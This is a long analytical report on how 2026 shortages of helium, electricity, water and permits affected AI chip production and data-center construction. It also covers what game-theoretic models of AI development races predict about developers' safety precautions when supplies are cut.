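The contrary reports are mostly forecasts. In March Tom's Hardware put the chip supply chain on a "two-week clock." The German broadcaster DW warned that a long shortage could make some companies scale back their data center plans. Kara wrote on June 9 that the 60-to-90-day reserves of East Asian fabs were almost gone by late May. By the rule, a factory with that much stock and an 88 percent loss would run out between May 9 and June 12, so Kara's date fits a factory that had replaced nothing. The fabs were still running in July, so they must have replaced much of the missing gas. S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges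 as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* also found that the industry had avoided immediate disruption, but warned of a lasting constraint if the trouble continued into the second half of the year. It did, and the evidence through early November includes no report of a fab that stopped for lack of helium.

Sales of AI chips point the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 2.5 times a year from 2024 to mid-2026. The data show signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips when its fiscal quarter ended in July.

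These estimates can't rule out a small loss. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a quarter with 10 percent fewer chips would set the trend back by about six weeks. An advanced chip spends around three months in the fab, and more time in packaging, so many of the chips sold by June had entered production before the war. The third quarter is a better test. Broadcom's shipments of Google's own AI processors rose about 65 percent from the second quarter to the third, to roughly 800,000 chips, and their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Many of those chips must have passed through the fabs during the shortage. The helium shock therefore had no visible effect on the pace of AI development and gave developers no new reason to cut safety tests short.

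### Who goes short first

Stocks and American helium only partly explain why the fabs did so well, since other buyers wanted that helium too. Helium is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so chipmakers can pay almost any price for it. Moody's analyst Andrei Quinn-Barabanov said that chip companies' margins let them outbid nearly all other users.

The spot price of helium, which buyers pay outside long-term contracts, more than doubled early in the war and had tripled by October, when helium traded at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet. GlobalFoundries, a large American contract chipmaker, expected the shortage to take about half a percentage point off its margin in each remaining quarter of 2026. If helium caused all of this and the company paid twice the old price, its helium bill before the war was about half a percent of its revenue. A company can absorb an extra cost of that size for years,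 and shutting a fab would cost it far more.

There was also enough helium left for chipmakers. They use about a quarter of the world's helium, and roughly 70 percent of the supply remained after Qatar's stopped, nearly three times what they needed. Other users had to cut back, which some can do more easily than a fab can. Owners of MRI scanners, for instance, can re-engineer the machines to recycle helium, and balloon sellers can mix in a little hydrogen, although Chan warns that too much could cause an explosion near a candle. There is more evidence about the chipmakers that got helium than about the users that went without.

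Long-term contracts protected many chipmakers, and gas companies rationed some customers, so price alone did not decide who got helium. Airgas, an American supplier, declared force majeure in March and told one customer to expect at most half of the helium it needed, according to a Wall Street Journal story, *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* (2026). One of the chipmaker Polar Semiconductor's three suppliers also limited how much helium the company could buy, while the much larger TSMC reported no trouble.

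A fab that runs short of a mineral has to choose which chips to make. Kara expected chipmakers to ration supplies in tiers that favored AI chips with very high margins, and S&P Global saw a gradual shift of scarce capacity toward the most profitable chips as a greater risk than a shutdown. Chips for cars and appliances would then run short before AI chips.

Memory chips are another test, although the strain there came from rising demand and not from a cut in supply. In May 2026 Marketplace reported that AI's demand for memory was squeezing the consumer electronics industry. Memory is a much larger part of an accelerator's cost than helium is, so AI companies probably outbid other buyers because they expect to earn so much from each chip. The squeeze is therefore evidence that AI buyers get scarce inputs first, but weaker evidence that they do so because an input is cheap.

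### When money can't buy the material

Chipmakers can outbid other buyers only while someone is still selling. In principle, they could have survived the loss of up to three quarters of the world's helium by buying everything that was left. They have much less room to do this with gallium. Almost no one outside China produces new gallium, and chips already account for most of what American industry uses, so chipmakers would mostly be bidding against one another. Makers of AI hardware might still win, but phone and radar makers would need the metal too, and armed forces have ways of getting it that don't depend on price.

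A single maker of one purity grade can cause the same problem even when lower grades are plentiful. High-purity quartz is a good example, because if the two producers at Spruce Pine stopped, a crucible maker could buy any amount of ordinary quartz but could not use it. Helium is a less convincing one. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* describes Ras Laffan as one of only two plants in the world able to produce semiconductor-grade helium. That can hardly be strictly true, because Asian fabs switched to American gas within about four months, so suppliers elsewhere can evidently reach the required purity.

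Governments can also restrict helium sales regardless of price. A buyer who offers ten times the going rate for Chinese helium still can't import it while the ban lasts. A health ministry could reserve gas for hospital scanners, or a defense ministry for rockets, even if a fab bid more. This matters more for Asia since the move to American helium, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan now depend most on a single government. Wang treats that as a new concentration risk. The danger is probably small for the suppliers of American AI developers, because the US government wants their chips. Chinese fabs face more risk, because they could outbid a balloon seller as easily as TSMC can, but an American export control would stop them from buying American helium at any price.

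## Do shortages of electricity and water slow AI development or move it elsewhere?

Chipmakers got through the helium shortage by outbidding other buyers for a gas that can be shipped in tanks. Electricity is harder to buy this way, because a data center can use only the power delivered to its site, over lines and transformers that take years to build. A developer short of power can wait, generate its own, or build where there is more to spare. Waiting slows AI development, while moving mostly changes which country or county hosts the data center.

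### From the power plant to the rack

In late 2025 the world's AI data centers could draw about 30 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI estimates that a typical free chatbot request uses only about 0.6 watt-hours. Mytton (2026) argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that forecasters were wrong to multiply such figures by the number of users, and should instead ask how much new demand AI creates, where, and what limits it. In July 2025 Anthropic expected the American AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, though this forecast may be too high because Anthropic would gain from faster permits. American electricity use had grown by less than 1 percent a year for two decades.

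Power plants send out electricity at high voltage to reduce energy losses over long distances. Transformers at a substation near the data center lower the voltage, and equipment inside the building lowers it again and feeds the racks. The developer applies to the local utility for a connection. Engineers study whether the nearby lines and plants can carry the new load and what the utility would have to add, and the utility and developer then agree on who pays. According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, American utilities have no standard way of managing these requests, which adds to the uncertainty for everyone involved.

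New power plants wait in a separate queue. Those that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a newsletter that tracks the queues. That median covers only completed plants. Of the capacity submitted between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had dropped out, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures published by the American Public Power Association. More than 40 percent of projects withdraw even after signing a connection agreement.

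A long queue is therefore a poor guide to how much power is coming. Federal regulators have tried to discourage speculative requests, and projects with an approved agreement now make up over 22 percent of queued capacity, which S&P Global (2026) takes as a sign that the reforms are working. But solar, batteries and wind account for 84 percent of these projects, excluding sites that combine several technologies. Data centers run day and night, so they need a lot of storage to run on solar and wind alone.

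That is why so many developers want gas. Gas plants in the queue grew from 247 to 305 gigawatts in the first half of 2026. If companies completed them at the same rate as past projects of all kinds, they would build about 40 of those 305 gigawatts. Gas plants also need turbines, and an energy consultant told Fortune that only a few companies can make the most efficient ones. GE Vernova, an American company, is one of them. In July it had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts, up from 100 a quarter earlier, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), on the Russian technology site ServerNews, reported that by November the company expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract at the end of the year, with an average price per kilowatt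 nearly 50 percent above that of 2025. Data center operators make up only about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers, so AI companies are competing with utilities for turbines.

Other equipment is slow to arrive too. Large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks, and the transformers that connect generators to the grid take 144, according to Quartz (2026). Transmission lines probably take the longest. American companies built 1,700 miles of high-voltage line a year from 2010 to 2014, but only 180 miles in the latest two years covered by a 2024 count.

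### What a one-gigawatt site costs

Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data center whose computing equipment can draw one gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. This includes the price of the servers and buildings spread over their useful lives, plus running costs.

The electricity bill follows from four of the model's inputs. The equipment runs at 71 percent of its maximum on average. For each unit of power it uses, the site draws 1.14 units, because cooling and power conversion take the rest. A year has 8,760 hours, and industrial electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. So the bill is

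1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 h × $0.0834 ≈ $591 million,

or about 7 percent of the total. Doubling the price of electricity would add another 7 percent to the cost of the site. The share depends on how long the servers last. If they wear out or become obsolete in three years, the site costs $13 billion a year and electricity is under 5 percent of it. If they last seven years, the site costs $7 billion and electricity is a little over 8 percent. Rental prices give a similar answer. An Nvidia H100, an older accelerator, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for more than $15,000.

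The owner pays nearly all of the remaining $7.9 billion a year, or about $660 million a month, whether or not the chips run. Leaving a finished site idle for a month therefore costs its owner more than paying double for electricity for a whole year. If the owner earned just enough to cover its costs, the price of electricity would have to rise about fourteenfold before switching off became cheaper. A developer that expects a delay can order its servers later or send them to another site, so $660 million is an upper bound on the monthly loss, though even a tenth of that would pay for a lot of expensive power.

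Some data centers have turned to refurbished jet engines while they wait, Quartz reports. GE Vernova took 61 orders in the second quarter of 2026 for turbines adapted from aircraft engines and 52 for heavy-duty ones, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026), though not all of those buyers run data centers. Fines are a weak deterrent at this scale. In the autumn, ServerNews reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced a $6.1 million penalty over the construction of a data center in Mississippi and a new legal dispute about gas turbines. The penalty is less than the cost of seven hours of idle time at Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site.

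### Chips without power, power without chips

How much a shortage of power matters depends on what else is short. Suppose a country's developers own N chips and have P watts of power available, and each chip does c units of computing work and draws w watts, including its share of the cooling. The compute they can actually use is

C = c × min(N, P/w).

A country's AI compute is limited by either its supply of chips or the power available to run them, whichever is smaller. If a country has a million chips but power for only 800,000, gaining or losing a hundred thousand chips doesn't change how much compute it can run. If another country has 300,000 chips and power for a million, every chip it loses reduces its compute, and a new power plant doesn't increase it.

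The United States appears to have more AI chips than it can power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company is short of power and no longer short of GPUs, the accelerators that do most AI work. Chips sit idle without powered buildings to house them. Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there treated electricity as a "solved problem," Fortune (2025) reported. Ma says China has difficulty turning that electricity into compute, because its own chips are less efficient and each answer costs more to produce.

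The extra electricity that less efficient chips use is only a small handicap for China. Power makes up 7 percent of costs, so a chip that needs twice the electricity for the same work raises total costs by only about 7 percent, and China has the electricity. Having too few chips is a bigger handicap. For this reason, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that compute outweighs China's advantage in infrastructure, and forecasts that Chinese developers will stay three to six months behind through 2028. That lag would shrink if American sites opened months late while Chinese ones opened on time.

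American construction has not obviously slowed, however. Since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is 2.3 times as much power and 3.3 times as much compute each year. The ratio between them, 1.4, matches Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy efficient each year. A developer that never got more power could therefore still increase its compute by about 40 percent a year, or nearly threefold in three years, by replacing its chips, though this is much slower than the present growth.

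These are records for single sites, though, and the richest companies get the best sites. Others may be waiting. OpenAI's Stargate project, which aims for more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, had only 0.3 gigawatts operating in April 2026, with six more American sites under construction. Quartz reports that many planned facilities can't proceed on schedule. Still, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The power shortage has probably slowed a very fast expansion somewhat without stopping it.

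Power shortages have moved data center sites within the United States. Companies plan their gigawatt sites in states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The Texas grid operator is outside the federal rules that shrank queues elsewhere, and its queue of power projects waiting to connect grew from 245 gigawatts in 2023 to 421 in June 2026. Gas grew fastest, reaching 49 gigawatts, 4.5 times its 2023 level, and S&P Global links that growth to the state's emergence as a data center hub. If suitable sites with a gigawatt of power ran out, developers could spread one training run over several places. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

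Limits on electricity tend to narrow the AI race to the United States and China, which are already ahead. Thirty gigawatts would be about 25 percent of generating capacity in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in Britain. Countries like these can host a few very large data centers, but not an expansion on the American or Chinese scale.

### The Gulf's offer

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates tried to join the AI buildout by offering American companies energy, capital and sites in exchange for chips and access to AI platforms, as CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes. By early 2026 the three countries were aiming for 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity, between a quarter and a third of the world's total at the end of 2025, and Nvidia was supplying up to 600,000 GPUs through Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint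 Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*.

The energy half of this bargain may be weaker than it appears. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who observes that energy costs more in the Emirates than in the United States and that the climate and small workforce make building harder. Epoch AI's Josh You suspects that companies plan sites there largely to please investors. Gulf sovereign wealth funds hold more than $5 trillion, and Gulf commitments to AI have reportedly reached about $300 billion.

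Then Iran attacked Amazon and Oracle data centers in the region and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site that OpenAI's partners plan to expand to 5 gigawatts. The World Economic Forum (2026) predicted in April that investors would start to prefer places that are safer and easier to insure over those with cheap energy. An analyst quoted in Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* named Northern Europe, India and Southeast Asia as candidates. The Middle East Institute argues instead that the Gulf's advantages, including its capital, survived the war and that its governments consider AI too important to give up.

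You's estimate of the worldwide effect is modest. He doubts that the Gulf was ever going to host more than a tenth of the world's AI data centers, and he expects other places, eventually including the United States, to absorb the displaced projects. Some capacity would still be lost, because projects that move to Virginia or Texas would join the same queues as everyone else. Gulf investment in AI runs to tens of billions of dollars a year, while total spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion, so losing the Gulf's share would hurt particular startups more than it would slow the field.

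The war also threatened data centers in Europe and Asia by raising the price of gas about 70 percent. You thinks a 10 to 20 percent increase in total costs could be enough to make companies cancel some planned projects there. Based on the figures for the one-gigawatt site, a 70 percent rise in the price of electricity would add only about 5 percent to total costs, or about 9 percent where electricity already cost twice the American price. So the projects most at risk are those run by smaller cloud companies with thin margins in places with expensive power. The large American firms could absorb the increase or build at home, where gas prices stayed level.

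### Taiwan's gas

Imported fuel is a chokepoint for Taiwan, which has no pipeline or power line to any neighbor. Gas generates 30 to 40 percent of the electricity in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, compared with 3 percent in mainland China. It arrives in Taiwan as liquefied natural gas, which is bulky, must be kept extremely cold, and is expensive to store. Taiwan has usually stored only enough gas for around 11 days of normal use.

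Under the rule for time to shortage, an 11-day stock lasts 33 days if a third of deliveries stop and 11 days if all of them stop. That is much less time than for helium, of which TSMC had about two months' supply.

The closing of the Strait of Hormuz, which cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied gas, hurt Taiwan's chip industry mainly by raising prices. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8 percent of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial rate of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, You estimates the bill at roughly $3 billion, under 3 percent of the company's revenue. If electricity prices had risen by the full 70 percent, the extra cost would have been about 2 percent of revenue, and TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit. You estimates that prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the factories.

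Taiwan's gas supply also held. Its government said an unnamed major gas-producing country had promised to meet its needs. American export terminals were already running at full capacity before the war, so sending Taiwan extra American gas would have meant diverting it from another customer. No chip factory in Taiwan reported closing for lack of power or helium.

A blockade of Taiwan would be far more dangerous than the loss of one group of gas suppliers, because no other seller could make up for it. Even then, the chip factories would not lose power at once. Taiwan gets 60 to 70 percent of its electricity from sources other than gas, which is seven to nine times what TSMC uses, and the government would probably cut off households and other industries before its chip plants. Much of that electricity comes from coal, which also arrives by ship but is easier to stockpile. However, the factories'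 own suppliers need power too, and a grid that has just lost a third of its generation may not be stable enough for machines that an outage of a fraction of a second can disrupt. Unlike the American queue for grid connections, a gas shortage in Taiwan could be the deliberate act of a hostile state.

### Water for chips and water for cooling

Chip factories use water mostly for rinsing, and data centers use it mostly for cooling. A large chip factory can take in up to about 10 million gallons (38 million liters) a day. Much of this comes out as wastewater that the factory can clean and reuse, but water that evaporates in a cooling tower is lost to the local supply.

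The heat from the one-gigawatt site's computing equipment sets a rough ceiling on the water the site needs for cooling. The equipment gives off an average of 710 megawatts of heat, or 710 million joules a second, and evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules. Removing all the heat by evaporation would therefore take about 296 kilograms of water a second, or 26 million liters a day (nearly 7 million gallons). Sites that can use cool outside air or dry cooling for part of the year need much less.

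Chip production in Taiwan continued through a severe drought that lasted until the rains returned around the end of May 2021. No typhoon had made landfall there in 2020, for the first time in more than half a century, and by spring several reservoirs were nearly empty. The government stopped irrigation on tens of thousands of hectares of farmland, compensated the farmers, and reduced the water supply to large industrial users in the driest areas. TSMC already reused most of its process water, and it brought in more by tanker truck. The shortage fell on rice fields instead of chip plants, much as the helium shortage of 2026 fell on other buyers, but here the government decided who would get less and the market had little to do with it.

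Suppose a change to dry cooling, which saves water, raised the site's power use by a tenth. The extra electricity would cost about $59 million a year, or only 0.7 percent of the total. If the utility couldn't deliver more power, however, the site would have to run about 9 percent fewer chips to free up enough for cooling. Developers can also look for undrinkable water. Most still use fresh water, but some projects plan to use wastewater from oil fields, according to a University of Houston report on the American power system.

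### Local bans

Water use, noise and electricity bills have turned many Americans against data centers. At least seven in ten Americans say they would oppose one near their home, according to the University of Houston report. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centers. The pause lasts up to a year and covers sites that draw 50 megawatts or more, a twentieth of what a one-gigawatt site draws (Jackson and Bernard 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, though governors and legislators elsewhere hesitated to follow New York (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In one week of September, eight more jurisdictions approved moratoria, and Woodford County became the first in Kentucky to ban data centers permanently (Urbano 2026, *Data Centers*).

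*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by the day after the midterm elections, Americans had voted on 47 local measures about data centers during 2026, and 46 of the results favored tighter controls. Such measures get onto the ballot mostly where opposition is already strong, which makes the results less surprising. Boise, Idaho, adopted a data center moratorium on November 10, and Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its own until June 2027. Memphis, Tennessee, had settled for a 135-day pause in October after its council split 6 to 6 on an 18-month one.

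It is hard to tell how much construction these votes prevent. Boise had no applications for very large data centers when it acted, so its moratorium has not stopped any yet. Data Center Watch, which tracks political risk to American projects, reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) that such early rules are becoming common. Most moratoria are also short and local, and a developer that one county turns away can go to the next. ITIF, a think tank that favors faster technological development, argues in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) for making it easier for every kind of project to connect rather than restricting one kind of customer.

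A local ban therefore moves a site more often than it cancels one, as long as other places welcome data centers, and fewer may do so in the future. Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named five states that might be next to stop construction, and Texas, the industry's preferred alternative, has begun to penalize operators that don't report their water use. If a few large states followed New York, developers would have to build more in the remaining ones, where the queues for power are already growing.

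### Who can turn the supply on or off

Most of these shortages are domestic, and the people who can ease or worsen them have no part in the race.

| What runs short | Who can ease or worsen it | Could a rival state use it? |
|---|---|---|
| American grid connections | Utilities, grid operators, state and federal regulators | No |
| Land, permits and local water | Cities, counties and states | No |
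| Gas turbines | A few manufacturers, mostly in the United States and allied countries | Hardly |
| Gulf data centers | Gulf governments, and Washington through chip licenses | Yes, by attacking them |
| Taiwan's gas | Exporting countries and shippers | Yes, by blocking the sea routes |

Even within the United States, authority over the grid is split. Virginia and Texas have handled requests from gigawatt-scale data centers differently, and their experience shows the limits of existing grid rules, according to the Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*. In May 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026*, which would require the federal energy regulator to issue a rule on connecting large users. Gas turbines come closest to an international chokepoint, but buyers are already finding other makers. ServerNews reported that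 South Korea's Doosan Enerbility had overtaken Germany's Siemens Energy in American orders.

Electricity is a poor bargaining tool between rivals because China can't offer to shorten the wait for a grid connection in Virginia. The American government could slow its own developers by refusing them connections, but if it acted alone, its lead over China would shrink. Both governments would have to limit power together to avoid that. The size of a large site's electricity supply would help each of them check on the other.

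Scarce power has led American developers to compete to secure it. Reserving a turbine for 2031 makes sense partly because a competitor might otherwise take the slot. This rush to secure inputs fits the argument that scarcity feeds a race, but a company that has reserved its power early may also feel less need to rush the release of its next model.

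## What do models of technology races predict when a supply can be cut?

A company that secures its power supply early may relax, or it may use the advantage to press on. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out which is likelier. A race model specifies what each racer can do and how much it values each outcome. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no racer can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Race models rarely include mines or straits, so a supply cut is represented as a change in how far ahead the leader is or how much each side minds losing.

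### Two teams that know each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models. Each team has a capability c for building the first powerful AI and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

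A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. Its expected payoff is then its own chance of avoiding a disaster, s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). So the follower gains by undercutting the leader only if

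s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader's payoff from winning is s, so it wants as much safety as it can afford. It can raise s to Δ/e before the follower has a reason to undercut it, and safety can't exceed 1. The result is

leader's safety = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives it as a special case of a broader model and shows that the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. If the two capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster falls from 67 percent at an enmity of 1 to 42 percent at 0.5.

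### Four supply cuts

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Nobody has measured these quantities for real developers, but the example shows whether each kind of supply cut raises or lowers the risk.

| What the cut does | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
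| Slows the follower | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Slows the follower and doubles enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Slows the leader | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Slows both by the same amount | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If a supply cut slows the follower and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but if enmity doubles, the same cut lowers safety to 0.3. As long as safety is below its maximum of 1, a cut raises it only if the lead grows by a larger factor than enmity. Here the lead grows by half, so the benefit disappears once enmity passes 0.75.

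Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity is high when states are already bitter rivals or when losing would do a state serious harm. Cutting a supply could raise enmity in both ways, because an embargo can add to the bitterness and convince its target that a dominant rival would use its position ruthlessly.

Chip restrictions may widen a lead only a little. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a follower that starts six months behind and makes about four fifths of its early progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in 12 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a stand-in for restrictions on its hardware, raises that to 13.5 months, an eighth longer. Halving the rate at which the leader's methods spread raises it to 14.9 months. If catch-up time is a fair measure of the lead, the hardware cut stops helping if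 it raises enmity from 0.5 to about 0.56.

When a cut slows the leader, its effect on safety depends on its size. If it lowers the leader's capability by 0.2, the teams are level and neither takes any precautions. If it lowers it by 0.4, the former follower is ahead by 0.2 and the winner's safety is back at 0.4. A government deciding whether to cut off a rival that is ahead would presumably welcome the second outcome, but to get there the race passes through its most dangerous point, where the teams are level.

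Slowing both teams leaves the pressure unchanged only if both lose the same absolute amount of capability. If each instead loses 20 percent of its capability, the lead shrinks to 0.16 and the leader's safety falls to 0.32.

A shared shortage also delays AI progress, which this model ignores because it doesn't include time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a rough estimate of the delay. In its scenario, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so the formulas imply that halving every company's compute at the start would stretch the 18 months to about 22, and that freezing compute at its starting level would stretch them to about 32. Four more months of safety research would make a given model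 about 30 percent less dangerous. The inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a one-time loss of chips causes a much shorter delay than an end to growth in compute.

### A follower that gambles

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, drop that assumption. In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

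A follower with little chance of winning, even if it cuts corners, gives up or waits until it knows more. A closer follower that badly wants to avoid losing deploys a version it doesn't fully understand. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can then get the same performance with less risk. Stafford and colleagues find that the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by how well the follower's cruder technology works. A race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a tie when that product is high, and less dangerous when it is moderate.

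If the follower in a race can also cause a disaster, cutting its supplies may make the race more dangerous. By the simple formula, any cut that widens the lead without raising enmity makes the race safer. But a wider lead may make a cautious follower reckless, unless the cut is so severe that the follower gives up. A reckless follower may make the leader hurry too, to end the race before the follower causes an accident. Chinese developers are months behind but can still build strong models, so they look more like a follower that would keep racing than one that would give up.

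Countries that hold a chokepoint but are not racing, such as the Netherlands, could in principle use it to help the follower catch up or the leader pull further ahead. Stafford and colleagues consider whether these countries should do either, and conclude that reducing enmity may work better.

Their model also gives a reason for caution about the extra time a shortage provides. In one example with low enmity, neither state deploys its most powerful version while the risk that it causes a disaster is above about 20 percent, but both deploy it at every stage once the risk is below about 17 percent. Safety research that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, unless further progress lowers the risk enough to make up for the added deployment. When enmity is higher, states are more willing to deploy regardless, so safety research is more likely to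 help.

### What each side knows about the other

In the simplest model the better score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part and measure how much a small advantage counts with a number m, which they call decisiveness. The better-placed state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × difference in scores)).

A racer that is ahead by 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time if m, the decisiveness of the race, is 5, and 99 percent of the time if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves the chance of winning. If more compute reliably produces better models, a race to build frontier AI is fairly decisive, which makes chips worth fighting over.

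Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover their capabilities are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back sharply on safety. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

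False beliefs about a rival can also make a country rush. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A country that overestimates its rival's hidden stock of chips could rush in the same way.

Secrecy also changes the effect of a shared shortage. Armstrong and colleagues show that if two teams know only their own capability, each sets its safety at its capability divided by 1 + e, where e is the enmity between them. With an enmity of 0.5, a team whose capability falls from 0.6 to 0.45 lowers its safety from 0.4 to 0.3, because it fears it has fallen behind. If the same shortage hits both teams and neither knows the other was hit, both lower their safety, although the lead and the enmity between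 them haven't changed. Both sides can at least see when a strait closes, though one may still not know how large the other's stocks are.

### Restraint out of self-interest

Two models from 2026 examine when racers would hold back voluntarily. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause in developing AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI. Unlike in the earlier models, a disaster can harm a state more than winning would benefit it.

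Under their formulas, a supply cut can change the game. Suppose the winner takes everything, skill matters much more than luck, and a disaster is twice as bad as a win is good. Two equally capable states will then both pause if each trusts the other to pause, and both race if they don't trust each other. The chance of disaster is zero if they pause and 15 percent if they race.

If a cut leaves one state behind by 0.2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The follower still races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and the chance of disaster is about 6 percent. The cut therefore rules out both the worst outcome and the best one. If a disaster were four times as bad as a win is good, the same gap would lead both states to pause.

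Roussel and colleagues also find that pausing gets easier as the advantage of winning shrinks. For equally matched states, reducing that advantage by 30 percent halves how harmful a disaster must be to sustain a mutual pause, from 1.6 times the value of a win to 0.8. A supply cut that convinces both sides that the winner will dominate the loser therefore makes a pause harder to sustain. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, which makes a pause more likely.

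*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed g. If the most capable AI gets ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's.

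In the version where the risk, λ, is constant once capability passes safety, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or moving together at the speed of safety is an equilibrium.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but moving at the speed of safety is.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the risk thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If a chip shortage lowers both companies' maximum speed from 1 to 0.75, rescaling time shows that 0.75 replaces the 1 in each formula, so the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5. At a risk of 0.4, the companies would have raced before the shortage but could now cooperate. At a risk of 0.6, they could have raced or cooperated before the shortage, but permanent racing is now ruled out.

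The benefit depends on safety research continuing at its old speed. If the shortage also cuts g from 0.5 to 0.25, the thresholds don't move. Safety researchers need chips too, so a developer that maintains their supply during a shortage does more for cooperation than one that cuts every team's supply by the same proportion.

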